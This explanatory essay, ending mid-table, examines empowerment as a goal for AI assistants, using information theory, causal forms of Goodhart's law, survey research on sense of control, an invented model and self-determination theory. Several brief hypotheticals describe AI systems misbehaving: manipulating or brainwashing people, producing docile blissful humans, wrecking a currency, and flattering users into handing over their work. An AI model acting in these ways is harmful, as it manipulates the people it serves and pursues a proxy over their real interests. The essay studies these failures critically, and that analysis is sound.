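# Control people win for themselves and control an AI assistant grants them

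## Empowerment as a goal for AI assistants, and why a good measure can fail

In AI research, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence future states of the world. Researchers usually measure it in bits, the unit of information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in a 2005 paper titled *Empowerment*, as a goal that an animal or a robot could pursue without anyone designing a new goal for each situation. Other researchers later proposed that an AI assistant should act to raise the empowerment of the person it serves. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, cite an early version from 2017, which suggested replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with the goal of keeping human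 empowerment high. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to assistants built on language models.

The hope behind the proposal is plausible, because people with more control over their lives tend to flourish, meaning that they do well on measures such as life satisfaction, mental health and everyday functioning. But many of them gained that control by learning a skill, working for it, or building up resources that nobody can easily take away, and some of the benefit may come from how they gained it. An assistant can give people control without any of this, and it is unclear whether that control does them the same good. No single study appears to test the whole question, so anyone who wants an answer has to draw on psychology, economics, political philosophy and experiments that give people AI help and then withdraw it.

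### Helping without guessing

The main attraction of empowerment is that the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person, guesses their goal and helps with that. *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the guess goes wrong when people behave more erratically than the assistant's model assumes, or when the true goal isn't among the candidates.

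They tested this in a small simulated grid, where a simulated person headed for a goal that only they knew and an assistant could move the heavy blocks in the way. In one version, four blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid. A goal-guessing assistant with a correct list of two candidates succeeded in every trial. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited next to it, with no move left that would reveal the mistake, until the trial ran out of time. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment didn't need a list of goals, and it succeeded every time. But it was slower, with the person taking 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal inference at its best. Since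 the person was simulated, the result is better evidence about the harm a wrong guess can do than about how well such help works for real people.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the case more broadly in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, arguing that human goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. Their robot therefore forms no beliefs about what a person actually wants. It uses a model of how people behave when pursuing different goals, and tries to keep a wide range of possible goals achievable. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic assistant could be both safe and useful.

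*Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) that shares its main title with the original paper, uses a corkscrew to illustrate the everyday intuition behind this idea. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned, and they can say so without first working out what they would do with the money or the freedom.

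### Counting control in bits

The formal definition treats the world as a communication channel. The person's action is the message that goes in, and the state of the world that follows is the message that comes out. Engineers call the most information a channel can carry its capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of this one:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the person's action (or a planned series of actions) and *S'* is the resulting state. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is taken over every way the person might choose among their actions, written *p(a)*, so the score depends on what they could do and not on what they usually do. Someone who rarely travels scores as high as a frequent traveller with the same car and the same roads.

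Activity alone does not give a person empowerment. Suppose a person has eight buttons, and each one sends them to a room picked at random. Their choice of button has no effect on which room they reach, so they have 0 bits of empowerment. Correlation between actions and outcomes doesn't count either. Salge and colleagues compute the measure from interventions, setting the action from outside and seeing what follows, rather than from observations of which actions and states occur together. Someone who carries an umbrella on wet days has no influence over the rain, so the correlation adds nothing to their empowerment.

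In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. Suppose one resident of a building with eight rooms has keys to all of them. They can reach any room, so they have log₂(8) = 3 bits. A second resident has no keys, but an assistant opens whichever door they name. Requests count as actions, and eight possible requests lead reliably to eight different rooms, so this resident also has 3 bits. If the assistant leaves, the first resident still has 3 bits, but the second can't leave their current room and has log₂(1) = 0 bits.

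| | Assistant present | Assistant absent |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with keys | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Resident who asks the assistant | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The first column alone can't distinguish these two people, and it is the one that an assistant at work would normally compute. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explicitly average the assistant's behaviour into the environment before they calculate a person's empowerment, so the assistant's way of responding becomes part of the channel. The calculation then makes no distinction between a door that opens to a key and a door that opens on request. It is possible to compare the columns, and in one of their worked cases Heitzig and Potham give a person more power while the robot is active than when it is not. But this takes a removal test, which is a second measurement with the assistant gone.

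The residents have different kinds of control. Self-won control rests on a person's own skill, effort or lasting resources. Assistant-granted control is control a person has only because an assistant acts for them, and only for as long as it does. The distinction depends on what the control rests on now, not where it came from. If the assistant cuts a set of keys and gives them to the second resident for good, that resident's control becomes self-won, although they did little to earn the keys. Du and colleagues come close to this distinction with the example of a person who faces a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path and let the person walk, or it could carry them. Both get the person down the hallway, but only the cleared path is still there after the robot has left. Du and colleagues aim for the clearing kind of help, while allowing that either may suit, depending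 on the context.

The figure of 3 bits is still correct, because the second resident can go anywhere in the building as long as the assistant is there. The problem arises when somebody uses the figure as a proxy for how well that resident's life is going and then tries to raise it.

### Goodhart's law and its causal form

This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that inflated them, so the winners turn out less good than they looked. In the extremal variant, optimizing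 the measure leads to unfamiliar conditions in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the optimizer's own actions break that relationship. In the adversarial variant, someone else with different aims breaks it.

The variant that matters for the two residents is causal Goodhart, in which a measure stops tracking a goal because someone raises the measure by a route that does not affect the goal. It can arise wherever the measure and the goal move together only indirectly, through the causes around them. Grades, for example, track learning because learning produces grades. A school that admits pupils with high grades is selecting, and those grades still carry information, with some noise. A teacher who changes the grades in the records is intervening. The pupils have learned nothing more, and the grades no longer indicate what they know.

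Manheim and Garrabrant, who use the example of the teacher, further divide such cases by which variable the intervention acts on. They also note that the failure can happen without uncertainty or a mistaken picture of how things are connected, because the action itself causes it. A drastic intervention can achieve less than a moderate one, and pushing further can be counterproductive.

Empowerment can fail as a measure in the same way. A survey that finds people with more control live better is based on people who gained control in the ordinary ways. An assistant that gives people control on request is intervening. If lives go better partly because of the skill and effort that usually produce control, the assistant raises people's scores for control without increasing their skill or effort.

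### The claim that empowerment resists Goodhart's law

Some advocates hold that empowerment is exempt, or nearly exempt, from this worry. The fullest statement of this view is *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell, who writes on the online forum LessWrong. It starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue much the same means, since money, knowledge, health and influence help with almost anything. Cannell argues that over a long enough horizon, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on the same path, which empowerment estimates directly. A safe AI would then only have to empower people, and would not need a detailed model of human values.

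In a comment thread on the forum, an advocate of the same position went further and called empowerment "about as immune to Goodharting as you can get". Another participant thought this a very large claim and asked for the reasoning, apparently with all four variants of Goodhart's law in mind. The advocate replied that under Goodhart's law, strong optimization drives the plans that serve a proxy away from the plans that serve the real goal. An AI with a crude happiness target might engineer docile, blissful humans, and one that maximized a share price might wreck the currency in which the price is quoted. But if the plans for all reasonable goals converge on empowerment, the advocate argued, then empowerment is as close as possible to all of those plans and is by definition the best possible proxy. The advocate conceded that any real system must approximate empowerment, and that someone might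 be able to game the approximation.

The thread's "by definition" depends on defining empowerment as whatever the plans of reasonable agents converge on. An assistant would instead compute the channel capacity in the formula above, and whether the two coincide has to be proved. Some of that proof exists. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that in worlds with a finite list of states, high empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task specified only later. The guarantee assumes that the unknown task comes from a distribution that favours no direction over any other. When some kinds of task are likelier than others, as is surely true of human purposes, a highly empowered state can be no help at all in adapting to the task.

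Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where maximizing empowerment leaves a person unable to reach any of their goals. An assistant can give the person a board of seven working switches while blocking every change that would achieve one of their four possible goals, or it can freeze the switches and leave the goals achievable. Over three steps, the board yields 3 × log₂(8) = 9 bits of empowerment, since at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or leave them alone. The helpful arrangement yields only log₂(13), or about 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at any of three moments or reach none. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board. The example is contrived, and in 1,000 randomly generated environments with no useless switches, empowerment and a score for goal attainability ranked states in moderately similar order (a rank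 correlation of 0.58, where 1 is full agreement). Even so, the example shows that empowerment, at least as an assistant can compute it, is not guaranteed by definition to serve the person's goals.

The second resident poses a different problem, because the control they receive is useful and takes them to any room they like. Even if instrumental convergence is entirely right and control helps with almost every goal, it implies only that a person who wants to reach a room is better off able to reach it. It doesn't settle whether it matters that the ability can disappear overnight, or that the person acquired no skill in getting it. Those questions are about what makes a life go well, while instrumental convergence is a thesis about means. The formula has the same limit. It is carefully designed to capture causation between a person's actions and the states that result, but it has no term for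 how those states, or the manner of reaching them, bear on the person's flourishing.

A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* asked how the formula would distinguish between two cases. In the good case, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the bad case, it spends Monday brainwashing the person into wanting power more, so that from Tuesday on they gather resources more effectively themselves. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would do better to generate the wealth for the person directly. This answer predicts which route the AI would take, but doesn't explain why the measure would favour the better one. The essay similarly remarks that it is probably easier for the AI to do the hard work than to change people's minds. If this prediction is right, much of the control people gained from such a system would begin as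 work it did for them, and how much they kept would depend on what it handed over permanently.

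## The causal argument, with a worked model

Large surveys give good evidence that control and flourishing are correlated, but weaker evidence that people benefit from extra control when an assistant gives it to them. Several arrangements of causes would produce the same correlation, and in some of them an assistant's help does little good.

### How closely control and flourishing go together

Most of the evidence concerns sense of control, a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them. Economists often call it locus of control, and describe it as internal when people think outcomes depend on their own actions and external when they attribute outcomes to luck, fate or other people.

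Kesavayuth, Tran and Zikos (2022), in *Locus of control and subjective well-being*, studied 17,428 people in an Australian survey of the same households, repeated every year. They compared each person with the same person at other times, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as genes or upbringing. When someone's sense of control was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher, their life satisfaction a year later was 0.111 standard deviations higher and their mental health 0.118 higher. The difference in life satisfaction is about as large as the one between having a job and being unemployed.

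This method can't remove the influence of things that change. Someone who learns a trade between two surveys may feel both more in control and more satisfied with life, and the estimated effect of control would then include the whole improvement in satisfaction. Kesavayuth and colleagues checked whether exercise, seeing friends and belonging to a club explained the link. Together these accounted for only 2.9% of the link with life satisfaction and 3.7% of the link with mental health. They treat the rest as a direct effect of control, but it would also include the effect of any cause they didn't measure, such as skill.

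Sense of control also predicts how long people live. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality*, followed 22,793 Americans, nearly all over 50, for up to twelve years, and 5,027 of them died. The quarter with the highest sense of control had a 21% lower risk of death than the quarter with the lowest, after adjustment for smoking, exercise, self-rated health and other differences. People whose score fell during the study had 1.81 times the risk of those whose score stayed the same. Li and colleagues take this last result as confirming a causal link, but it is weak evidence for one, because a serious illness can both lower a person's sense of control and shorten their life.

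The pattern also appears outside rich countries. Assari, Najand and Donovan (2025), in *Sense of Mastery Explains Social Patterning of Health*, analysed answers from 207,919 adults in 23 countries, including Kenya, India and Brazil. On a standardized scale, where 1 would be a perfect match, they estimated that feeling in control had a link of 0.175 with life satisfaction and 0.240 with happiness. But they had only one round of answers and a single question about control.

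These studies measured people's sense of control, which can differ from channel capacity, the quantity in the formal definition of empowerment. Li and colleagues used ten statements, among them "I can do the things that I want to do" and "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do". The resident who relies on an assistant to open doors might agree with both. Agreeing with the second would lower their score, although they have as much empowerment as the neighbour with keys. Sense of control therefore seems to capture some of the dependence that channel capacity leaves out. It can also err in the opposite direction, since a person who presses a disconnected button just before the lift doors close may feel in control while having no influence. So even if felt control causes flourishing, that wouldn't show that more empowerment improves anyone's life.

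### Where the correlation could come from

We can draw the possible causes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from skill to control, because people who can drive, cook or negotiate can bring about more of what they want. Another runs from skill to flourishing, because being good at something can be satisfying in itself and can bring income and respect. A third runs from lasting resources, such as savings or a house, to control. There may also be an arrow directly from control to flourishing, because people who can influence events are better able to get what they need. Another may run from flourishing to control, if people who are doing well have more energy to take charge.

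An assistant that acts for someone adds a new arrow into control but adds nothing to skill. Any benefit must therefore come through the effect of control on flourishing, while the correlation in the surveys reflects all the arrows in the model. This difference matters only if the other arrows are substantial.

The backward arrow has fairly good support. In *Mastering the canvas of life*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 13,771 Americans over 50, using three surveys four years apart. They tested 59 possible predictors of later sense of control, adjusting for earlier sense of control and earlier values of all the predictors. People with life satisfaction one standard deviation higher had a sense of control 0.10 standard deviations higher four years later. The figure was 0.15 for positive emotions, 0.14 for purpose in life and 0.13 for optimism. Most physical conditions, including heart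 disease, diabetes and cancer, predicted little or nothing.

These effects are about as large as the ones Kesavayuth and colleagues found in the other direction. The two studies used different countries, ages and methods, so they don't show that the arrows are equally strong, but the backward arrow is hard to dismiss. Kim and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce their results by itself. For life satisfaction, a factor associated with both variables by a risk ratio of 1.42 would be enough (roughly, one that made high scores on each of them 42% more likely). That is a fairly weak association, so a shared cause could explain some of the apparent backward effect.

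Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same upbringing, so if these produce the correlation, it should vanish when researchers compare the twins in a pair. *The role of locus of control in adulthood outcomes* (Xue, Kidd and colleagues, 2020) found that it mostly did. Among Australians in general, and within pairs of fraternal twins, a more internal locus of control went with better results on most adult outcomes. Within identical pairs, most of these associations were no longer statistically significant, except those with regular exercise and occupational rank. An earlier version, which the economics network GLO circulated in 2019, described the result as "substantial upward bias" in previous estimates.

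The result may not extend to life satisfaction, because the outcomes were mainly education, occupation, income and healthy habits. Identical twins also tend to be very alike, so random error in the questionnaire makes up more of the measured difference between them and can hide a real effect. Still, we would expect this result if family and genes contribute heavily to both control and success.

Life events are another possible shared cause, since losing a job or a partner could reduce both a person's control and their happiness. *The instability of locus of control* (Nguyen, Schurer and Mitrou, 2025) found that adults' locus of control does react to such events, though only briefly, whereas economists had thought it barely reacts. If people's sense of control returns to its old level after a shock, it might also drift back after an assistant raises it, and then even the felt benefit of granted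 control would fade.

The evidence on skill is thinner. In the 23-country data, Assari and colleagues found that financial insecurity was the strongest predictor of a low sense of control (-0.152), while education had a very slight negative association with sense of control (-0.006). Education is a crude measure of skill, and they warn that it may mean different things in different countries. Still, a result so close to zero gives little support to the view that skill is the main source of people's sense of control.

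Control might also build skill. Botha and Dahmann (2022) argue that self-control must depend on the belief that one has some control over what happens. A person who expects effort to make no difference has little reason to practise. On this view, an assistant could make people more capable by giving them early successes that encourage them to attempt more. This is a serious objection to the causal argument, which assumes that granted control leaves skill unchanged or reduces it. It also complicates the statistics, because adjusting for skill to isolate the effect of control would also remove any benefit that control produces by building skill.

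### Which kind of causal Goodhart this is

*New paper* (2018), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two arrangements that make causal Goodhart possible. Either the goal causes the measure, or a third thing causes both. The evidence on control suggests that both occur. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three types of causal Goodhart.

In what they call a shared cause intervention, someone changes a variable that drives both the measure and the goal. Their example is a teacher whose pupils sit two tests. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils may do better on both, but the two sets of scores will probably correlate less, because differences in test-taking skill now explain less of the variation between pupils. Similarly, a programme that taught people practical skills would give them more control and leave them better off, but control would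 become a less reliable sign of who was flourishing.

An intermediary intervention changes something on the path from the goal to the measure. Suppose people who are doing well keep up their friendships, and their friends lend them cars and help them move house. Flourishing then raises control through friends' help. An assistant that supplied the same help to a lonely person would raise their control without giving them the friendships.

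In metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else alone, like the teacher who changes grades. Granting control directly is closest to this type, because the assistant raises the person's control, but not by improving their skill, resources or flourishing.

The match is only approximate, however. A teacher who changes a grade creates a false record, but a resident who relies on an assistant really can go into any room. The assistant would match the teacher exactly only if it tampered with the calculation of empowerment while the doors stayed locked. Manheim and Garrabrant's version also breaks the relationship between measure and goal completely. If control has any direct effect on flourishing, granting it does some good, so the relationship weakens but doesn't disappear.

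An assistant may also have side effects, since people who get help may stop practising. Manheim discusses this kind of side effect in a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018), using the example of killing birds to protect crops when the birds also eat crop pests. He distinguishes mistakes about how things are already connected from actions that change the connections, and considers the second more worrying and harder to avoid. An assistant's designers could make both errors by overlooking the role of skill in the original correlation and then building something that causes skill to decline.

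### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how much these distinctions can matter. All its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and none is an estimate of a real effect. Let *S* be a person's skill and *R* their lasting resources. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1 across the population. Let *A* be the assistant's contribution, *E* the person's control and *F* their flourishing:

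$$E = S + R + A$$

$$F = 0.6S + 0.2E$$

Skill helps twice here: directly, with a weight of 0.6, and again through control, which has a weight of 0.2.

Before anyone has an assistant, *A* is 0, and substituting the first equation into the second gives *F* = 0.8*S* + 0.2*R*. The slope that a survey would find is the covariance of *F* and *E* divided by the variance of *E*:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,E)}{\mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{0.8 + 0.2}{1 + 1} = 0.5$$

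People with one more unit of control therefore have, on average, 0.5 more units of flourishing. But an assistant that grants someone one unit of control raises their flourishing by only 0.2 units. The other 0.3 comes from skill. In the survey, people with an extra unit of control also have half a unit more skill on average, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An employer who hired people for their high control would also get that extra skill, but someone who receives control from an assistant doesn't gain the skill.

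| Change | Effect on control | Effect on flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill rises by 1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Resources rise by 1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Assistant grants 1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Assistant grants 1, and skill falls by 0.3 | +0.7 | -0.04 |
| Assistant then leaves, and skill does not recover | -0.3 | -0.24 |
| Assistant grants 1, and skill rises by 0.3 | +1.3 | +0.44 |

The last two columns give changes from the person's starting point. An assistant that looked only at control would count the case of declining skill as a success, since control rises by 0.7. But flourishing falls slightly, because the loss of skill directly lowers it by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the gain in control raises it by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Once the assistant leaves, the person loses the granted control and still lacks the skill, so their flourishing is 0.24 below where it began.

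Resources and the assistant have the same effect while both are in place, so in this model earning control adds nothing by itself. Skill is valuable because it has a second route to flourishing, and resources differ from the assistant only in that they remain. If the assistant handed over something permanent, such as a set of keys, it would count under *R*, and the 0.2 would last.

Surveys taken after the assistant arrives may not reveal any of this. If the assistant gives every person one unit of control, everyone's score rises by the same amount, and the slope between control and flourishing is still 0.5. Suppose instead that a training programme brings everyone up to the same high level of skill. The remaining differences in control then come only from resources, and the slope drops to 0.2, even though anyone whose skill rose by one unit gained four times as much as they would have from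 the assistant's unit of control. Whether the correlation persists is therefore a poor guide to whether the help worked.

The model leaves out a lot, including any effect of flourishing on control. It is also linear, so a unit of control is worth as much to someone who can already go anywhere as to someone who can't get out of bed, which is surely wrong. For people with very little control, the real effect could be much larger than the model's 0.2.

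Medicine has met the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in the 1980s, compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs were known to suppress. The irregular beats were a good warning sign, but suppressing them with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths.

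*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies similar reasoning to the scores that developers use to train and evaluate AI systems. It argues that the relevant test is whether each proposed improvement in the surrogate brings a matching improvement in the target, not whether the two are correlated. Optimization stops being useful once the matching improvement stops. In the invented model, raising control through skill passes this test, while raising it through the assistant fails it from the first unit.

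### Less help, no help or harm

Someone who doubts the value of control granted by an AI assistant might mean that it helps less than the correlation suggests, that it doesn't help, or that it does harm. These claims need different evidence, and someone can reasonably accept the first and reject the other two.

To show directly that granted control helps less than expected, researchers need to compare the slope of flourishing on control in a survey with the gain from an actual grant in the same population. They could give an assistant to a random half of a group, measure everyone's control and flourishing, and divide the average gain in flourishing by the average gain in control. In the model, the result would be 0.2, compared with a survey slope of 0.5. The slope will exceed the true effect if a shared cause raises both control and flourishing, or if flourishing itself raises control. The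 findings of Xue and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues are therefore indirect evidence that already makes the claim likely, though we can't tell the size of the gap from them.

It is much harder to show that granted control doesn't help at all, and surveys of control and flourishing can't do it alone. If flourishing were equal to skill, *F* = *S*, control would have no effect, yet the slope in the survey would again be 0.5. The slope would also be 0.5 if skill had no direct effect and *F* = 0.5*E*, in which case control granted by an assistant would raise flourishing by the full amount the slope predicts. With the right amount of random variation added to flourishing in each case, the correlations would match as well.

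| Rule for flourishing | Slope in a survey | Gain from granting 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| *F* = *S* | 0.5 | 0 |
| *F* = 0.6*S* + 0.2*E* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *F* = 0.5*E* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Good measurements of skill would help separate these cases, because the slope among people with equal skill is 0, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. But skill is hard to measure, and there may be other, unknown shared causes. Convincing evidence for the claim would be a randomized trial large enough to rule out all but a trivial benefit. A small trial that found no significant benefit wouldn't be enough. The claim also looks implausible as a general rule, since it would mean that helping a paralysed person leave the house did nothing for them.

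To show harm, researchers must compare people who received help with similar people who did not, because skills can decline with age or disuse in any case. The result also depends on when they measure it. Let *e* be the amount of skill a person loses while receiving one unit of control. While the assistant is there, their flourishing changes by 0.2 - 0.8*e*, so they are worse off only if *e* exceeds 0.25. After it leaves, the change is -0.8*e*, so any lasting loss of skill leaves them below their starting point. If *e* is 0.1, the person gains 0.12 during the help and is 0.08 below their starting point afterwards. Whether they gain overall depends on how long each period lasts. Ten years of help followed by one year without it would be a large net gain, provided that the loss stayed at 0.1.

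Detecting this kind of harm therefore requires a removal test, but the test isn't enough on its own. If people perform a task worse after losing an assistant, that shows *S* has fallen. To show that their lives are going worse, researchers would also have to measure flourishing before, during and after the help, and keep measuring long enough to see whether the skill comes back.

The length of a trial can change its result even if the person always keeps the assistant. Suppose the person loses 0.1 units of skill in each year of help. Their flourishing is 0.12 above its starting level after one year and 0.04 above it after two, but 0.04 below it after three. A one-year trial would find a clear benefit and seem to give the designers a good reason to release the assistant. Manheim expects causal mistakes to surface in a similar way, during full deployment rather than in the limited tests before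 it.

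## Competence and autonomy: what self-determination theory predicts

The invented model gave skill a direct effect on flourishing but did not explain why being good at something should improve a person's life. Self-determination theory does. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed it from experiments on motivation that began in the early 1970s. Its central claim is that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. An assistant can give people more control while leaving one of these needs unmet, so the theory makes fairly specific predictions about when such control will benefit them.

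### The three needs

In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) define a need as something a person must have to grow and stay psychologically well, rather than anything they badly want. People can want things that do nothing for them, and they can suffer from lacking something they never valued. Deci and Ryan also hold that satisfying only one or two of the needs isn't enough, so a person with plenty of autonomy and close friends would still do badly if they never felt competent.

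Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, describe what satisfies and what frustrates each need:

| Need | Satisfied when a person | Frustrated when a person |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts willingly and stands behind what they do | feels pressured, or pushed in an unwanted direction |
| Competence | does things capably and can use and extend their skills | feels ineffective, helpless or a failure |
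| Relatedness | feels close to other people and significant to them | feels excluded or lonely |

Deci and Ryan give the example of a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and becomes absorbed in the music. He wouldn't enjoy it if someone forced him to play, or if he couldn't master the piece. A self-playing piano would give him the same music whenever he liked, and he could use it willingly, but it would do little to satisfy his need for competence.

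The three needs in self-determination theory are competence, autonomy and relatedness, and control is not one of them. Many surveys of control measure internal locus of control, the belief that outcomes depend on one's own actions. Deci and Ryan object to equating this belief with autonomy. A salesperson on commission may be sure that their income depends on their own efforts and still feel driven by the pay. Deci and Ryan also treat an unusually strong desire for control as a likely result of needs that went unmet in the past. If they are right, an assistant that responds to this desire by giving the person more control may leave the original need unmet.

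Researchers usually measure the needs with the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, a 24-item questionnaire. It scores satisfaction and frustration separately because a person can lack satisfaction without being frustrated. An athlete struggling with a new technique may feel little competence that week without feeling like a failure. But someone who does feel like a failure can't also have their need for competence satisfied.

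The questionnaire records how people feel, so it can miss a gap between felt and actual competence. Someone who takes credit for an assistant's work may score high on competence while their own skill declines. A removal test would reveal the decline.

### Relying on an assistant willingly

In *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, Deci and Ryan (2012) use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly. They treat it as separate from dependence, which they define as relying on others for goods or guidance. People often use "autonomy" to mean independence, and in that sense anyone who relies on an assistant has less of it. In Deci and Ryan's sense, a patient who thinks over a doctor's recommendation and decides to follow it is autonomous despite depending on the doctor, but one who follows it only because the doctor is intimidating is controlled. People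 can also be independent against their will, when others refuse them guidance and make them "go it alone".

Some research on adolescents supports the distinction. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, describe studies in Belgium, China and Greece that separately measured whether teenagers made decisions themselves or left them to their parents, and how willingly they did so. The two were distinct, and willingness had a stronger and more consistent link with well-being than independent decision-making did. The findings are correlational, and a parent differs from an AI assistant in many ways, but the findings count against the idea that relying on someone is in itself bad for people.

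The theory therefore predicts that help from an assistant can fully satisfy the need for autonomy if the person wants that help. The resident who asks an assistant to open doors may be as autonomous as the neighbour with keys. But if the resident asked for keys and the landlord insisted on an assistant instead, the resident could feel controlled, even while making the same requests and having the same doors opened. Empowerment would be 3 bits in either case.

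But wanting the help at the time may not be enough. Deci and Ryan count seduction as well as coercion as ways to control someone, so an assistant that flattered a person into handing over more and more of their work could undermine their autonomy without forcing them. By contrast, they advise doctors whose patients smoke to explain that quitting matters for the patient's health, admit that it is hard, and promise to respect whichever choice the patient makes. An assistant could offer to take over a task in a similar way, making it easy to say no.

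### When success isn't the person's own

Competence is more at risk. Deci and Ryan report that praise and other positive feedback make people more interested in an activity for its own sake, apparently because it makes them feel competent. But a 1978 study by Fisher found that this happens only when people feel responsible for having done well. Later research by Nix and colleagues found that success left people more interested and energetic only when they had also acted autonomously.

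Suppose an assistant writes a job application and the employer praises it. The applicant now has more control, since they can produce a good application whenever they need one. But if they believe the assistant did the work, they learn nothing about their own ability from the praise, and their need for competence is no better satisfied. The theory's main prediction about assistant-granted control is that a person's influence over events can grow while the part they experience as their own doing shrinks. Experiments that measure the motivation of people helped by AI test this more directly than research on praise does.

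How strongly the prediction applies depends on what competence means. Chen and colleagues describe it as feeling effective and capable of achieving desired outcomes, which someone with a reliable assistant could rightly feel. Vansteenkiste and colleagues add the chance to use and extend one's skills, which an assistant that does the whole task takes away. Assistant-granted control could satisfy the need quite well if people flourish from feeling able to get results, but mostly couldn't if they have to exercise a skill. Questionnaires about how capable people feel can't easily settle which is right.

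The effect on competence also depends heavily on the task. Deci and Ryan connect interest and growth with challenges that suit a person's ability. Turning a key isn't such a challenge, so a resident who asks for doors to be opened gives up almost no competence. Someone who directs an assistant through a house renovation still contributes a lot, because they have to make plans, spot mistakes and choose between options, and they may get better at all of it. The theory doesn't specify how large a person's share of the work must be before they feel responsible for the result.

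An unmet need is less serious than a frustrated one. A person who hands their tax return to an assistant hasn't failed at taxes, and may get all the sense of competence they need from their job or gardening. The theory predicts harm most strongly when an assistant takes over most of the activities in which a person used to feel capable, or when its help implies that they can't manage alone. Relatedness could suffer too if the assistant replaces favours that used to bring friends round.

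The theory also points to a loss that the invented model left out. In the model, people benefited from a skill just by having it. But a good cook whose assistant makes dinner every night may keep the skill for years and still go without the satisfaction of using it. A removal test would not detect this loss, because the cook could still produce an excellent meal. Researchers would have to ask people how competent they feel while they still have the help.

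### Evidence that meeting the needs improves lives

Most of the evidence that these needs matter is correlational. Chen and colleagues gave an early version of the questionnaire to 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, whose average age was 20. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being independently of the other two, and frustration of each predicted ill-being. These links were about equally strong in all four countries, and no weaker among people who had less desire to have the needs met. This suggests that people could lose something by giving up competence even if they didn't much mind giving it up.

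Diary studies come closer to showing cause and effect because, like the Australian survey, they compare each person with themselves at other times. Deci and Ryan describe a two-week study in which people felt better on days when they felt more autonomous and competent. A cheerful mood could still explain the result, since it might make people feel more capable.

The largest body of evidence concerns other people's support for the needs. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) combined 881 samples totalling 443,556 people. After correction for measurement error, life satisfaction correlated 0.42 with support for autonomy, 0.46 with support for competence and 0.50 with support for relatedness. The competence figure comes from only three samples with 1,125 people. Results across the whole analysis also varied widely between studies, so an average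 may not describe any particular setting well.

Slemp and colleagues define support for competence as things like clear expectations, informative feedback and tasks that match a person's ability. Their list doesn't include doing the task for the person, so the correlation fits an assistant that coaches people much better than one that does the work for them. Even the coaching kind of support had a correlation of only 0.14 with how well people performed.

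Experiments have tested whether supporting the needs causes any improvement. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 studies with 30,088 participants. In 58 of the studies, the researchers assigned people or groups at random. A typical programme might train doctors or exercise instructors to offer choices, explain their reasons and help people solve problems, while a comparison group would get less of this or none. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.29 means the average person in the programme did better than about 61% of the comparison group.

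| Outcome | Effect at the end of the programme | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling supported in one's needs | 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| Competence | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 |
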